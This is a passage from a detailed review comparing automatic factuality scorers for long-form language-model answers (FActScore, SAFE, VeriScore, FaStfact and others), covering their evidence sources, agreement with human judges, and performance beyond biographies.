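These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare counts, not verdicts on individual claims. Suppose Google supports 40, 30 and 20 claims in three responses, and Wikipedia supports 20, 15 and 10. The correlation would be 1, although Wikipedia supports only half as many claims. Differences in length can also raise the correlation, since a longer response usually contains more supported and unsupported claims. The correlation was lower for unsupported claims, which matter most to someone looking for errors.

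In a more useful test, Amatya and colleagues compared the released version of Huang and Chen's trained model with the model it started from, using 190 LongFact prompts. The trained model led in F1@100 by 2.68 points with web search and by 3.13 points with a rebuilt index of the same size from the same month. That 0.45-point difference could easily be noise, because one model's score shifted by 1.5 points when the researchers scored it twice on 64 prompts.

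Checking against either the web or all of Wikipedia led to the same conclusion about that pair of models. The two sources could still give different absolute scores, or rank a larger group of models in a different order.

### Is the single article to blame?

The simplest explanation for the two results is that one article contains far less than the whole encyclopedia. A biography mentions films, schools, towns and colleagues, and many details about them are in other articles. Flaherty's case shows how this can cause an error, but not how often it does.

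This explanation is an inference, because the two tests also differed in their prompts (biographies or LongFact) and their search methods (word matching over short windows or a stronger retriever). The biography test reported precision, while the LongFact tests reported the gap between two models and correlations between counts. A direct test would check the same claims against the subject's article, all of Wikipedia and the web, with the same retriever for both Wikipedia searches.

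Min and colleagues rechecked 30 claims that their annotators had marked unsupported after being free to search all of Wikipedia, and found support on the wider web for only three (10%). In the biographies that Amatya and colleagues checked, the web supported about 7 of the 22 claims that the person's own Wikipedia article didn't (32%). If the two sets of claims were comparable, these figures would suggest that much of the evidence missing from the person's own article was elsewhere in Wikipedia. However, the 10% figure comes from a small sample of claims about little-known people, and the two studies used different models and checkers.

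However, other figures from Min and colleagues suggest that articles about related subjects did not matter a great deal. If they had, the program should have rejected many facts that the annotators had accepted. On ChatGPT's biographies, the variant that used ChatGPT with retrieved passages gave about 15 wrong verdicts per 100 facts and overestimated the score by 6.8 points, which together imply that it wrongly rejected only about four facts in 100.

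That low number may understate the effect. The annotators may have read little beyond the person's own article, even though they were allowed to. ChatGPT may also have accepted some facts from memory when the passages didn't contain them. Checking against a single article is still a plausible cause of much of the drop, but these studies don't show how much.

### Are search snippets enough?

A verifier that searches the web may not receive the relevant part of a page. Wan and colleagues found that the average snippet has about 24 words and often breaks off mid-sentence, while the average page they downloaded has 7,054 words. They argue that snippets make verifiers label claims inconclusive even when the web contains a clear answer.

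Their scorer, FaStfact, handles evidence in four steps:

1. The model that extracts a claim also judges it from memory. If it gives a definite label with a probability above a set threshold, FaStfact keeps that label and doesn't search.
2. For the remaining claims, FaStfact searches the web using the claim as the query and downloads the full text of the pages it finds.
3. It cuts the pages into chunks and uses BM25 to select those that best match the claim.
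4. A language model reads these chunks and decides whether they support the claim, refute it, conflict with each other or provide too little evidence. It can also mark the claim unverifiable, which removes it from the score.

Step 1 adds another knowledge source, the model's own memory. This saves searches, but if the model is confidently wrong about a claim, FaStfact never retrieves the full pages that could correct the mistake.

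Wan and colleagues illustrate the advantage of full pages with the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets included a growth rate for all mobile phones in late 2010 and a forecast for smartphones in 2015, but no figures for the whole period, so it found too little evidence to judge the claim. FaStfact retrieved a page with a table of annual sales, which rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015. It marked the claim refuted, as the human annotators had.

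The verifier correctly rejected the claim of "27% annually" growth, but its reasoning was weak. It rejected the claim because growth varied from 59% in the first year to 14% in the last, although "27% annually" could mean an average. The claim is still wrong as an average, because the table implies average annual growth of about 37%.

The same page shows the risk of checking claims against full pages. Its table lists smartphone sales of about 1.34 billion in 2023, but its text gives shipments that year as 43 billion, more than five phones for every person on Earth. If a model had repeated the 43 billion figure, the page would have supported it.

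FaStfact's ten pieces of evidence for the smartphone claim also came from only two documents, eight of them from the page with the impossible figure. VeriScore's ten snippets came from a wider range of pages. Full pages provide more context, but choosing the chunks that best match a claim can leave the verifier dependent on one source. Limiting the number of chunks from each page would reduce this risk.

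The smartphone claim is also unusually easy to check against a full page, because one table settles it. Song and colleagues investigated 15 inconclusive claims by hand and confirmed only one, even with full pages and further searches. With a sample of 15, the true share that could be confirmed this way might be much higher, perhaps as high as 30%. Even so, the result suggests that short snippets are not the main reason claims remain inconclusive.

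Many claims have no single passage that could confirm or refute them. Song and colleagues looked at 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers to general questions and its continuations of nonfiction books. The supported claims resembled encyclopedia text. One was that Indigenous women in Australia did not have full voting rights until much later, and a snippet gave the year as 1962.

The unsupported claims often made connections that no search result stated. One was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, but no snippet mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era. Another was that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing world. Checking that would require judging many documents together, and even downloading ten full pages might not be enough.

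Full pages are therefore most useful when a specific fact is in a table or far down a page. It is less clear how much they improve scores in general, because FaStfact also extracts claims differently from VeriScore and skips some searches. Comparing the two scorers therefore can't isolate the effect of using full pages.

### Storing the evidence

Live search results change, so it is hard to compare a model tested today with one tested next year. *VeriFact* introduces a scoring method that searches Google live, with several queries per claim. To keep results comparable, its benchmark, FactRBench, includes complete web pages for each of its 1,096 prompts. The researchers used these stored pages to evaluate twelve models.

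All twelve models were therefore scored against the same evidence. Storing the pages also protects the benchmark from sites that change, disappear or block access. A single Wikipedia dump has the same advantages, but stored web pages can include sources outside Wikipedia.

The drawback is that the collection may lack evidence for a new model's correct fact if none of the answers used to build the collection mentioned it, whereas a live search could look for that evidence. The researchers saved the pages they found while checking answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B to 649 prompts from an earlier benchmark, and human answers to 447 questions from Reddit.

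This could favor the four models whose answers determined which pages were saved. They could have had this advantage only on the first set of prompts, so if it were large, their precision should fall more than other models' on the Reddit questions. In the published scores, precision falls by an average of 6.0 points for those four models and 6.8 points for the other eight. This suggests the advantage isn't large, but the check is rough because the Reddit questions may be harder for some models than for others.

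All twelve models had lower precision on the Reddit questions, by 2.5 to 12.9 points. The questions may be harder, or pages collected for human answers may cover less of what models tend to write. A live search on a sample of the unsupported claims would help separate these explanations.

### Freshness, names and bad sources

A fixed source also becomes outdated. Suppose someone asks two models where and when the latest Summer Olympics took place. One answers Tokyo in 2021 and the other Paris in 2024. A scorer using Huang and Chen's copy of Wikipedia from December 2021 would probably support the outdated answer and reject the correct one, while a scorer using live search should do the opposite.

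Bang and colleagues nevertheless have a good reason to exclude the web from HalluLens, which is meant to measure hallucination. They define hallucination as output inconsistent with the prompt or the model's training data. By this definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 isn't hallucinating if it gives the Tokyo games as the latest. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia because most modern models have presumably trained on it, and they consider web search more suitable for measuring factuality. Their argument therefore supports using a fixed source to measure hallucination, whereas FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore are meant to measure factuality.

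Wikipedia is an imperfect substitute for a model's training data. Models also learn from books and other websites, so a claim may match the training data and still have no support in Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues reduce this problem by asking questions based on specific sections of Wikipedia articles and avoiding obscure topics, though a model can still add details from elsewhere.

Their scorer searches only the Wikipedia article that inspired the question and articles whose titles contain names from the prompt, then selects the five passages most similar to each claim. This avoids many irrelevant pages, which the researchers say can cause confusion, but it would miss the evidence about Hackford. A prompt for Flaherty's biography doesn't mention *The Devil's Advocate*, so the film's article wouldn't be searched.

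Widening the search fixes that problem but makes it easier to confuse people who share a name, as probably happened with the claim about Jessica Barboza's birthplace. Restricting the search to one article prevents this confusion if the article exists and is about the right person. Searching all of Wikipedia falls in between, since it can also return articles about people with the same name.

Wikipedia is usually easier to trust than an arbitrary web page, but it also contains errors, such as the one about the film *Kick*. A web scorer may find sources that correct such an error or pages that repeat it. VeriScore's instruction to consider whether a source is trustworthy may reduce the risk of accepting a repeated error. Ten search results that agree are stronger evidence if their sources are independent, because otherwise they may all copy the same error. None of the three scorers counts independent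 sources separately.

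## Which method agrees best with human judges?

Three head-to-head tests have compared these scorers with human verdicts. In each test, a scorer that the researchers had built themselves did best overall. Of the three older scorers, VeriScore came closer to the human verdicts than SAFE in both tests that included them. SAFE came closer than FActScore in the only test that included both, but that result depends heavily on which sources the judges could consult.

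### BAFE and the 786 biography facts

Zhao and colleagues collected 18 biographies written by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 3.1 model, which gave them 786 atomic facts. Three university students, who could search the whole internet, judged whether each fact was supported, and the majority verdict counted as correct. All three agreed on 685 facts (87%), and Fleiss' kappa was 0.77.

| Scorer | Facts matching the majority verdict | Agreement |
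|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 550 | 69.97% |
| SAFE | 664 | 84.48% |
| BAFE | 702 | 89.31% |

BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation) is the researchers' own scorer. It checks each fact at up to two levels:

1. A language model compares the fact with a Wikipedia page, following FActScore's method. If the page supports the fact, BAFE accepts it and stops.
2. If not, GPT-4o mini rewrites the fact so that it makes sense alone and writes one Google query. A model then compares the fact with the titles and snippets of the top five results. BAFE marks the fact unsupported only if this level fails too.

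BAFE's second level can only turn rejections into acceptances. BAFE matched the students on 152 more facts than FActScore did. If BAFE's first level gave the same verdicts as FActScore, the second level must have accepted at least 152 facts that FActScore rejected and the students considered supported. That is 19% of all the facts and almost two thirds of FActScore's 236 mismatches.

Many of these mismatches may not be errors by FActScore's own standard, which is whether Wikipedia supports a claim. The test shows how well one Wikipedia article can substitute for the whole internet. That matters to someone checking a biography's accuracy, but it doesn't show how well FActScore judges support in Wikipedia. When compared with annotators who were also limited to Wikipedia, FActScore's ChatGPT variant matched about 85% of their verdicts on ChatGPT's biographies, which is close to SAFE's result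 in this test.

The design also suits BAFE, because the students were told to use reliable sources "such as Wikipedia and Google search results", the two places BAFE searches. BAFE's lead over SAFE is 38 facts, or about two per biography, so a few unusual biographies could account for much of it.

Two examples in the paper show how SAFE went wrong. One fact was that the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations. SAFE's searches kept returning the same snippet, which gave the film's total across all awards, "75 wins & 50 nominations", just before the words "Academy Awards". SAFE misread this as 50 Academy Award nominations and rejected the fact. BAFE's single search also returned a Wikipedia snippet with the correct number. The other fact was that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia article describes his stage career, but SAFE's snippets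 didn't mention it.

Overall agreement doesn't show how well a scorer finds errors. A scorer that accepted everything would agree with the students on every supported fact, so even 84% agreement could be unimpressive if a large share of the 786 facts were supported. Zhao and colleagues don't report that share.

### FaStfact-Bench

Wan and colleagues tested scorers on a wider range of texts. They took 20 questions from each of five sources, covering biographies, general questions, expert questions, descriptions of concepts and objects, and open-ended writing. Four models answered all 100 questions, producing 400 responses. Ten annotators then wrote a reference list of claims and verdicts for each response.

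The table compares each scorer's average score with the score based on the annotators' work. All the scorers used the same backbone model. The ExpertQA scorer is adapted from FActScore but searches Google.

| Scorer | Score | Gap from human score | Average error in number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.792 | | |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 0.012 | 3.4 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 0.107 | 7.3 |
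| ExpertQA | 0.919 | 0.127 | 21.3 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 0.168 | 14.3 |

FaStfact leads by a wide margin, but the annotators created the reference by correcting FaStfact's own output. On average, they left 14.8 of its 17 claims per response unchanged, reworded 0.9, removed 1.2 and added 2.2. They also reviewed its verdicts. If they had started from VeriScore's output, VeriScore would probably have come much closer to the reference.

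FaStfact's small overall gap also depends on errors that cancel out. It scored the biographies at 0.677, well above the human score of 0.522, and scored the other four sources too low. For example, it gave the open-ended writing tasks 0.774, when the human score was 0.889. Its average gap across the five sources is 0.073, about six times the reported overall gap. VeriScore's average gap by source can't be much smaller than its overall gap of 0.107, so FaStfact would still lead on this measure, but by much less.

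The other scorers' results are also hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, a version of F1@K in which K is the number of claims on the response's reference list. Recall falls if the number of supported claims is above or below K. A score of 0.960 would require almost all of SAFE's claims to be supported and their number to be close to K. Yet SAFE's total was off by 14 claims per response, where K averaged about 17. For the other scorers, Wan and colleagues may have used the ordinary formula, which doesn't penalize extra claims. If so, part of the gap comes from the formula rather than the scorers' judgment.

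These problems affect SAFE and VeriScore more equally, so the ranking of those two is better evidence than FaStfact's lead. But FaStfact's extraction prompt is adapted from VeriScore's, so the reference list largely follows VeriScore's definition of a claim, which probably helped VeriScore.

### ElementCheck and the sentence-level test

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues turned the same annotations into FastFact-Sent, a test of individual sentences. For each claim on the reference lists, a program found the most similar sentence in the response, and GPT-5.1 checked whether that sentence stated the claim. If not, the program tried the next most similar sentence, up to five times. This produced 5,020 sentences from 380 responses. Two people checked 500 of the matches and agreed with GPT-5.1 on 97.4% and 95.2% of them.

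The researchers built the test to evaluate their own scorer, ElementCheck, which works as follows:

1. A language model selects the sentences worth checking and replaces their pronouns with names.
2. It lists the pairs of things that each sentence connects. "Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" might give Huang and NVIDIA, NVIDIA and 1993, and NVIDIA and California. Together, the pairs form a network.
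3. The program searches Google with the whole sentence and keeps ten snippets.
4. If the network is in one piece and no two things in it are more than three links apart, as in the NVIDIA example, a model judges the whole sentence at once.
5. Otherwise, the model judges each pair separately. If it finds no contradiction but some pairs lack evidence, it writes new claims about those pairs and searches again.

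Wang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a scorer's accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones. About 82% of the sentences are supported, so a scorer that labeled every sentence as supported would have an ordinary accuracy of about 82% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The table averages the published results over the five sources. Each figure covers only the sentences for which that scorer gave a verdict.

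| Backbone model | SAFE | VeriScore | FaStfact | ElementCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.3% | 69.5% | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 61.5% | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | not tested | 62.0% | 59.2% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not tested | 59.3% | 62.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | not tested | 66.7% | 61.4% | 72.4% |

VeriFastScore, a faster version of VeriScore by Rajendhran and colleagues, uses its own trained model and scored 66.9%. SAFE was too expensive to run on more than one backbone model.

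FaStfact did worse than VeriScore with three of the five backbones, even though the reference verdicts started as corrections of FaStfact's output. Its large lead on FaStfact-Bench therefore doesn't mean it judges individual statements better.

ElementCheck scores highest with four backbone models but not with GPT-4o mini. Wang and colleagues also compared the scorers on the 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and FaStfact had all judged using GPT-4o mini. VeriScore had a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, ElementCheck 73.8% and FaStfact 65.1%. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. ElementCheck was clearly ahead only when scorers also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from those without enough evidence, a distinction that VeriScore's final score doesn't use.

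The test's format may favor ElementCheck, which judges sentences. The other scorers judge claims, so a program had to match their claims to sentences. If several claims matched one sentence, a single unsupported claim made the sentence count as unsupported. Scorers that split sentences into more claims, such as SAFE, therefore had more chances to mark a sentence unsupported.

That may be one reason why SAFE did little better than chance. Another possible reason is that it accepts too many claims, which its high score on FaStfact-Bench also suggests. If so, its 84% in Zhao and colleagues' test and its 55% here are compatible, provided most of the 786 facts were supported.

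The differences between backbones should be read with some caution. VeriScore's coverage, the share of sentences for which it gave a verdict, is the same to one decimal place with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on all five sources. This would be unlikely if each model had extracted its own claims. Both models may have verified the same set of claims, in which case the table mainly compares how well they verify claims.

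ElementCheck's second search seems to improve accuracy more than its network does. In a version that didn't use the network to choose which sentences to split, adding the second search raised balanced accuracy from 55.3% to 70.5%. Using the network to choose those sentences raised it only to 71.3%, but greatly reduced the number of repeat searches.

Wang and colleagues also tested FaStfact with ten snippets in place of full web pages, leaving the rest of its pipeline unchanged. Its balanced accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.0%, so full pages gave it no visible advantage on these responses.

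### The audit of VeriScore

The October 2026 audit by Amatya and colleagues is different because they weren't proposing a scorer of their own. It covered 300 claims from answers by six versions of a small Llama model, 200 from biographies and 100 from responses to general questions. Two of the researchers judged whether VeriScore's search results supported each claim, not whether the claim was true.

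The two annotators gave the same verdict on 203 claims, and VeriScore agreed with them on 84% of these (Cohen's kappa 0.65). These figures leave out the claims on which the annotators differed, which are probably the hardest. VeriScore agreed with one annotator on 80% of the claims that person judged and with the other on 75%, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (78%).

On the 203 claims, the annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so they considered 35% of the rejected claims supported. If these rates applied to a model with a measured precision of 60%, the corrected figure would be:

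0.60 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.72

The corrected precision would be about 72%, because many more supported claims were wrongly rejected than unsupported ones wrongly accepted.

This calculation isn't a general correction, because the sample's mix of claims differs from that of real answers. Amatya and colleagues chose equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant ones within each group. In the untrained model's biographies, only about 12% of supported claims are irrelevant. If VeriScore is better or worse at judging irrelevant claims than relevant ones, the 97% and 65% would change in a more typical sample.

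The rates also depend on the share of claims that are supported. The published figures imply that VeriScore accepted about 60% of the 203 claims, so the calculation is most reliable when measured precision is near 60%. For a model with a measured precision of 35%, it gives a corrected figure of 57%. If VeriScore instead rejected about 19% of supported claims and accepted about 6% of unsupported ones, as it did in the audit, the corrected figure would be 38%.

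The audit suggests that VeriScore is too strict, while FaStfact-Bench suggests that it is too generous. The audit is better evidence on this point because it examined individual verdicts. The FaStfact-Bench score also depends on the number of claims and on a formula that doesn't seem to fit the results.

### Has anyone shown that VeriScore is superior?

Chen and colleagues state in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that earlier work showed VeriScore to be superior. The main evidence in the VeriScore paper is a study in which annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's. That study tested how well the methods extract claims, not whether VeriScore's verdicts or final scores were closer to human ones. Song and colleagues did compare verdicts with human labels, but only to choose a backbone model for VeriScore.

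*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, which shares three authors with *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, also chose VeriScore over FActScore and SAFE. The paper argues that VeriScore extracts more sensible claims, suits more topics because it uses Google snippets instead of Wikipedia, and is more efficient because it checks fewer claims. These are reasonable arguments about design, but SAFE also uses Google, so the second one favors VeriScore only over FActScore.

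EWE is a system that pauses a language model as it writes to check each new sentence. If the sentence contains an error, EWE deletes it and the model tries again with the correct information. This raised the VeriScore of Llama 3.1 70B by 2 to 6 points on four sets of prompts. But EWE's checker is adapted from VeriScore's extraction and verification models, so some of the gain could come from removing claims that VeriScore would mark as unsupported, whether or not they are wrong.

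The researchers therefore also ran human evaluations to check that higher scores reflected more factual answers. This is a useful test of whether people see an improvement when the VeriScore rises, but it can't show that VeriScore is better than FActScore or SAFE. That comparison would require all three methods to score the same answers.

### The missing comparisons

No group without its own scorer appears to have tested any two of FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore against the same human verdicts. The closest substitutes are tests of two scorers by researchers who built neither but were promoting a third.

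| Pair | Tested by | Closer to human judges |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore and SAFE | Zhao and colleagues | SAFE |
| SAFE and VeriScore | Wan and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | VeriScore in both |
| FActScore and VeriScore | Apparently nobody | Unknown |

The first two rows don't show that VeriScore is better than FActScore, because the tests used different texts, judges and measures, and FActScore's result depended on allowing the judges to search the internet.

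Two results come close to a direct comparison of VeriScore and FActScore. On FaStfact-Bench, VeriScore was slightly closer to the human score than ExpertQA's adaptation of FActScore. Magomere and colleagues also got better results with VeriScore's extraction prompt than with FActScore's. Neither tests FActScore's full method, which includes checking claims against a Wikipedia article.

A fair comparison would run both programs on the same biographies and collect two human verdicts on each claim, one based only on Wikipedia and one based on the whole web. That would separate FActScore's mistakes in reading Wikipedia from the limits of Wikipedia itself.

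## Do the scores hold up outside biographies?

Much of the evidence for these scorers comes from biographies, which are easier to score than most of what people ask chatbots to write. A biography mainly names people, places, works and dates, which a scorer can search for. One sentence is often enough to confirm a short claim such as "Lanny Flaherty is an actor." Every person in FActScore's prompts also has a Wikipedia article to check against.

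Biographies can be hard for models to get right, even though they are easy to score. When Song and colleagues ran VeriScore on GPT-4o, they found support for 54% of the claims in its biographies, compared with 67% in its simple explanations and 85% in its LongFact answers. Many of the biography prompts are about little-known people, about whom models often make mistakes.

Evidence also becomes scarcer as subjects become more obscure. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. As the subjects moved further from the starting point, the share of claims found true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share found false stayed below 2%. The rest were unverifiable. The paper concludes that the model did not make more false claims about obscure subjects, but the figures can't establish this because some of the unverifiable claims may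 be false.

### How much of a text is checkable?

Song and colleagues measured how many verifiable claims VeriScore's extractor found per sentence in GPT-4's responses to different kinds of prompts.

| Kind of response | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.03 |
| Answers to prompts from real ChatGPT conversations | 0.92 |
| Answers to FreshQA's mostly short questions | 1.00 |
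| Simple explanations (ELI5, from a Reddit forum) | 1.71 |
| Answers to history questions | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Answers to LongFact prompts | 2.24 |
| Continuations of nonfiction books | 2.31 |

The extractor found about one claim per story, although the stories averaged 34 sentences. Chat answers had fewer than half as many claims per sentence as biographies.

FActScore and SAFE also extract claims from opinions and advice. Suppose an answer about houseplants contains 18 verifiable claims, 15 of them supported, and 12 opinions or pieces of advice, such as "Ferns make a room feel calmer." A scorer that extracts only the verifiable claims would give the answer 15 ÷ 18, or 83%. One that extracts all 30 and finds no support for the other 12 would give it 15 ÷ 30, or 50%, although the factual errors are the same.

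SAFE's relevance check wouldn't solve this problem, because advice about houseplants is relevant to a question about houseplants. Trivial claims can instead raise the score, since a statement like "A fern is a plant" is easy to support.

### SAFE's 38 topics

LongFact has 38 topics, but Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human labels only on biographies. According to Song and colleagues, Wei's team applied SAFE only to LongFact's prompts about objects, not those about concepts. Some topics, such as sports, contain only "who", "what" and "can you tell me about" questions. An answer about a football club is structured much like a biography.

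The later sentence-level test by Wang and colleagues covered biographies and four other sources. SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 58.7% on biographies and between 53.0% and 55.7% on the others; guessing would give 50%. This fits the criticism that SAFE suits biographies best, but it did poorly even on those. With the same backbone model, GPT-4o mini, VeriScore scored between 68.0% and 70.3% on all five sources, including 69.1% on biographies.

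### The 2024 benchmark of 16 models

Song and colleagues used VeriScore to rank 16 models on 50 prompts from each of six sources. GPT-4o had the highest average score, at 66.5, followed by GPT-4 at 65.5 and Claude 3 Opus at 61.2. The best open-weight model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 58.5, and the small Gemma 2B came last with 27.4. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

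The researchers used Kendall's tau to test whether a model's rank on one kind of text predicts its rank on another. Tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table compares the ranking on each source with the ranking by average score.

| Source | Kendall's tau with the average |
|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.83 |
| Simple explanations | 0.82 |
| LongFact | 0.78 |
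| History questions | 0.73 |
| Nonfiction books | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 0.56 |

These figures overstate the agreement between sources, because each source contributes to the average. Tau calculated directly from the published scores is about 0.69 between biographies and simple explanations, but only 0.39 between biographies and ChatGPT conversations. In the second case, 83 of the 120 pairs of models keep the same order and 36 reverse it.

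The clearest example is the second version of Mistral 7B, which ranked first on the conversations (54.8) but eleventh on biographies (30.0). GPT-4o ranked first on biographies (56.7) but scored 51.5 on the conversations.

Song and colleagues conclude that models have different strengths and that evaluations need several kinds of prompts. But chance may explain some of the reordering, because 11 of the 16 models scored between 48.6 and 54.8 on the conversations, and 50 prompts are too few to rank such close scores reliably. On biographies, the same 11 models ranged from 14.1 to 56.7. Either way, a biography score is a poor basis for choosing a model for everyday chat.

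### Longer claims and missing links

Claims also tend to be longer outside biographies. Song and colleagues sampled 200 of FActScore's atomic facts and 200 claims that GPT-4 had extracted from its own simple explanations. The atomic facts averaged 7 words, and GPT-4's claims averaged 12. Some of this difference probably comes from the extraction methods, since FActScore splits sentences more finely and leaves pronouns in place.

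Some claims stay long however a scorer splits them. One example is the claim that medieval travelers and crusaders depended on established infrastructure for clean and consistent water. Splitting it at each "and" would produce more claims, but each would be almost as long.

Other claims can be split but lose their point when they are, such as the claim that Chuck Norris's victory "solidified" his reputation. Three annotators judged that claim whole, using the same search results, and each gave a different verdict.

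Explanations and summaries depend on causal connections that search snippets seldom state outright. VeriScore found no support for the claim that spreading a train's load over several axles reduces the stress on individual parts, a claim Song and colleagues consider reasonable. It also found no support for the claim that General George Marshall's leadership and strategic acumen led to the flawless execution of a maneuver in the Philippines. To confirm that claim, a checker would need an account of the maneuver, evidence that it went flawlessly and a reason to credit Marshall's leadership.

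All three scorers handle such claims poorly. FActScore and SAFE often drop the connection, as in the herbarium example, while VeriScore is more likely to keep it and then reject it for lack of evidence. An answer that correctly explains why something happened may therefore get a lower VeriScore than one that only lists facts.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a checker that compared claims with Wikipedia pages rather than snippets and still rejected some true claims that the pages supported. Those claims tended to be vague or to need extra reasoning.

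### Everyday prompts

In *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested scorers on requests that people had sent to chatbots. They grouped the requests by topic and used a Llama model to judge which ones called for verifiable answers, and only 45.8% did. From these they chose 1,000 prompts on 150 topics, favoring those that had led models to produce the most unsupported or undecidable content. Travel itineraries, medical questions and recipes were among the most common requests.

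The researchers then scored four models with FActScore, SAFE, Factcheck-GPT (an earlier scorer) and their own scorer, VERIFY. They didn't test VeriScore. The table shows factual precision on the hardest prompts.

| Model | FActScore | SAFE | VERIFY | Factcheck-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.1% | 67.4% | 75.7% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.5% | 64.7% | 73.8% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.3% | 65.8% | 70.1% | 82.8% |
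| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 64.8% | 68.6% | 83.8% |

The same GPT-4o answers score from 57% to 87%, depending on the scorer. FActScore also barely separates the models, with 1.8 points between the highest and lowest, compared with 7.1 for VERIFY. The backbone models explain some of the differences between scorers, because VERIFY ran on Llama 3 70B and the others on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues couldn't run FActScore as designed, because a request for a travel itinerary, for example, has no matching Wikipedia article. They instead matched each atomic fact to the five closest Wikipedia topics. They also found that splitting text as finely as FActScore does, which suits biographies, removed context that the verifier needed.

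People labeled 4,467 claims from answers to 40 prompts to test which scorer was most accurate. VERIFY's results correlated best with the human labels across responses, although Factcheck-GPT was generally more accurate on individual claims. Every method received claims that VERIFY had extracted, so the comparison tested only the verification steps and doesn't show how FActScore or SAFE would do with claims they extracted themselves.

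VERIFY labels a claim undecidable if the evidence doesn't settle it. Two annotators examined 570 such claims and judged 57% of them factual. Song and colleagues, who checked different claims by hand, could confirm only one in 15. The two groups may also have required different amounts of evidence, but the larger sample is a strong reason not to treat undecidable claims as false.

Even a scorer that leaves out opinions can penalize a model for its adjectives. Llama 3.1 405B had a smaller share of unsupported claims than the 70B version but more undecidable ones, partly because it used more words such as "solid" and "well-known". For example, when the larger model called a book a solid foundation for learning the Debian operating system, VERIFY labeled the claim undecidable. The smaller model called the same book a guide to Debian basics, and VERIFY labeled that claim supported.

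Some of the prompts ask for opinions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *FACTORY* that 16% of FactBench's hard prompts do, based on words such as "best" and "top". One such prompt asks which countries are strongest in the video game *Civilization 5*. A low score on such a prompt may reflect the question more than the model's knowledge.

Human reviewers checked that FACTORY's 10,156 prompts were factual, unambiguous and answerable. The researchers gave six models retrieved documents and had people judge the claims in 100 sentences from each model. Precision was about 90% on LongFact, 85% on FactBench's hard prompts, 75% on FACTORY and 60% on FACTORY's hardest 421 prompts. Prompts can therefore be difficult without asking for opinions.

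However, FACTORY doesn't show how well scorers handle explanations, because the instructions for generating its questions ruled out "why" and "how" questions and those about an event's impact or significance. Chen, Li and colleagues also used a version of VeriScore to select questions on which Llama models had less than 60% precision. This may have favored questions for which VeriScore often failed to find evidence, although the human judges also found many unsupported claims.

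### Specialist science

Wang and colleagues tested their scorer, ElementCheck, alongside SAFE and VeriScore on two specialist datasets. AdjuvantBench contains 69 answers about vaccine adjuvants, which strengthen the immune response, and CatalystBench contains 160 answers about catalysis. The table shows VeriScore's balanced accuracy, with the share of sentences for which it gave a verdict in parentheses.

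| Backbone model | Five general sources | AdjuvantBench | CatalystBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% (85%) | 60.3% (69%) | 61.9% (67%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% (92%) | 64.9% (51%) | 65.1% (25%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.0% (92%) | 59.4% (87%) | 52.0% (86%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% (85%) | 72.1% (77%) | 53.1% (58%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 66.7% (91%) | 61.1% (84%) | 57.6% (84%) |

VeriScore did worse on CatalystBench with four of the five backbones. The exception, GPT-5.1, gave verdicts on only a quarter of the sentences. Results on AdjuvantBench were mixed. SAFE, which ran only on GPT-4o mini, was close to chance on both benchmarks, at 52.6% and 51.6%. ElementCheck's balanced accuracy on CatalystBench was also low, between 55.9% and 62.8%.

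The labels make these results hard to compare with the general ones. Experts marked the incorrect sentences in CatalystBench, and Wang and colleagues counted all the others as supported. VeriScore's "unsupported" verdict on a correct sentence therefore counts as a mistake even when the search found no evidence for that sentence. The test measures how well a scorer finds scientific errors, which is what a scientist would want to know, but not how well it judges whether evidence supports a claim.

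### Medicine and other languages

Medicine provides further evidence about long claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. By a strict standard, GLM-5.2's quotes supported 67% of its claims under 25 words but only 30% of those with 35 or more. By a more lenient standard, they supported at least 97% of claims at every length, which suggests that the quotes often backed only part of a long claim.

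Claim length had little effect for GPT-5 mini, whose strict rate was 81% for the shortest claims and 79% for the longest, so long medical claims are not always hard to support. The study didn't test FActScore, SAFE or VeriScore, but VeriScore also requires evidence for every part of a claim, so it may have similar difficulty when the evidence is incomplete.

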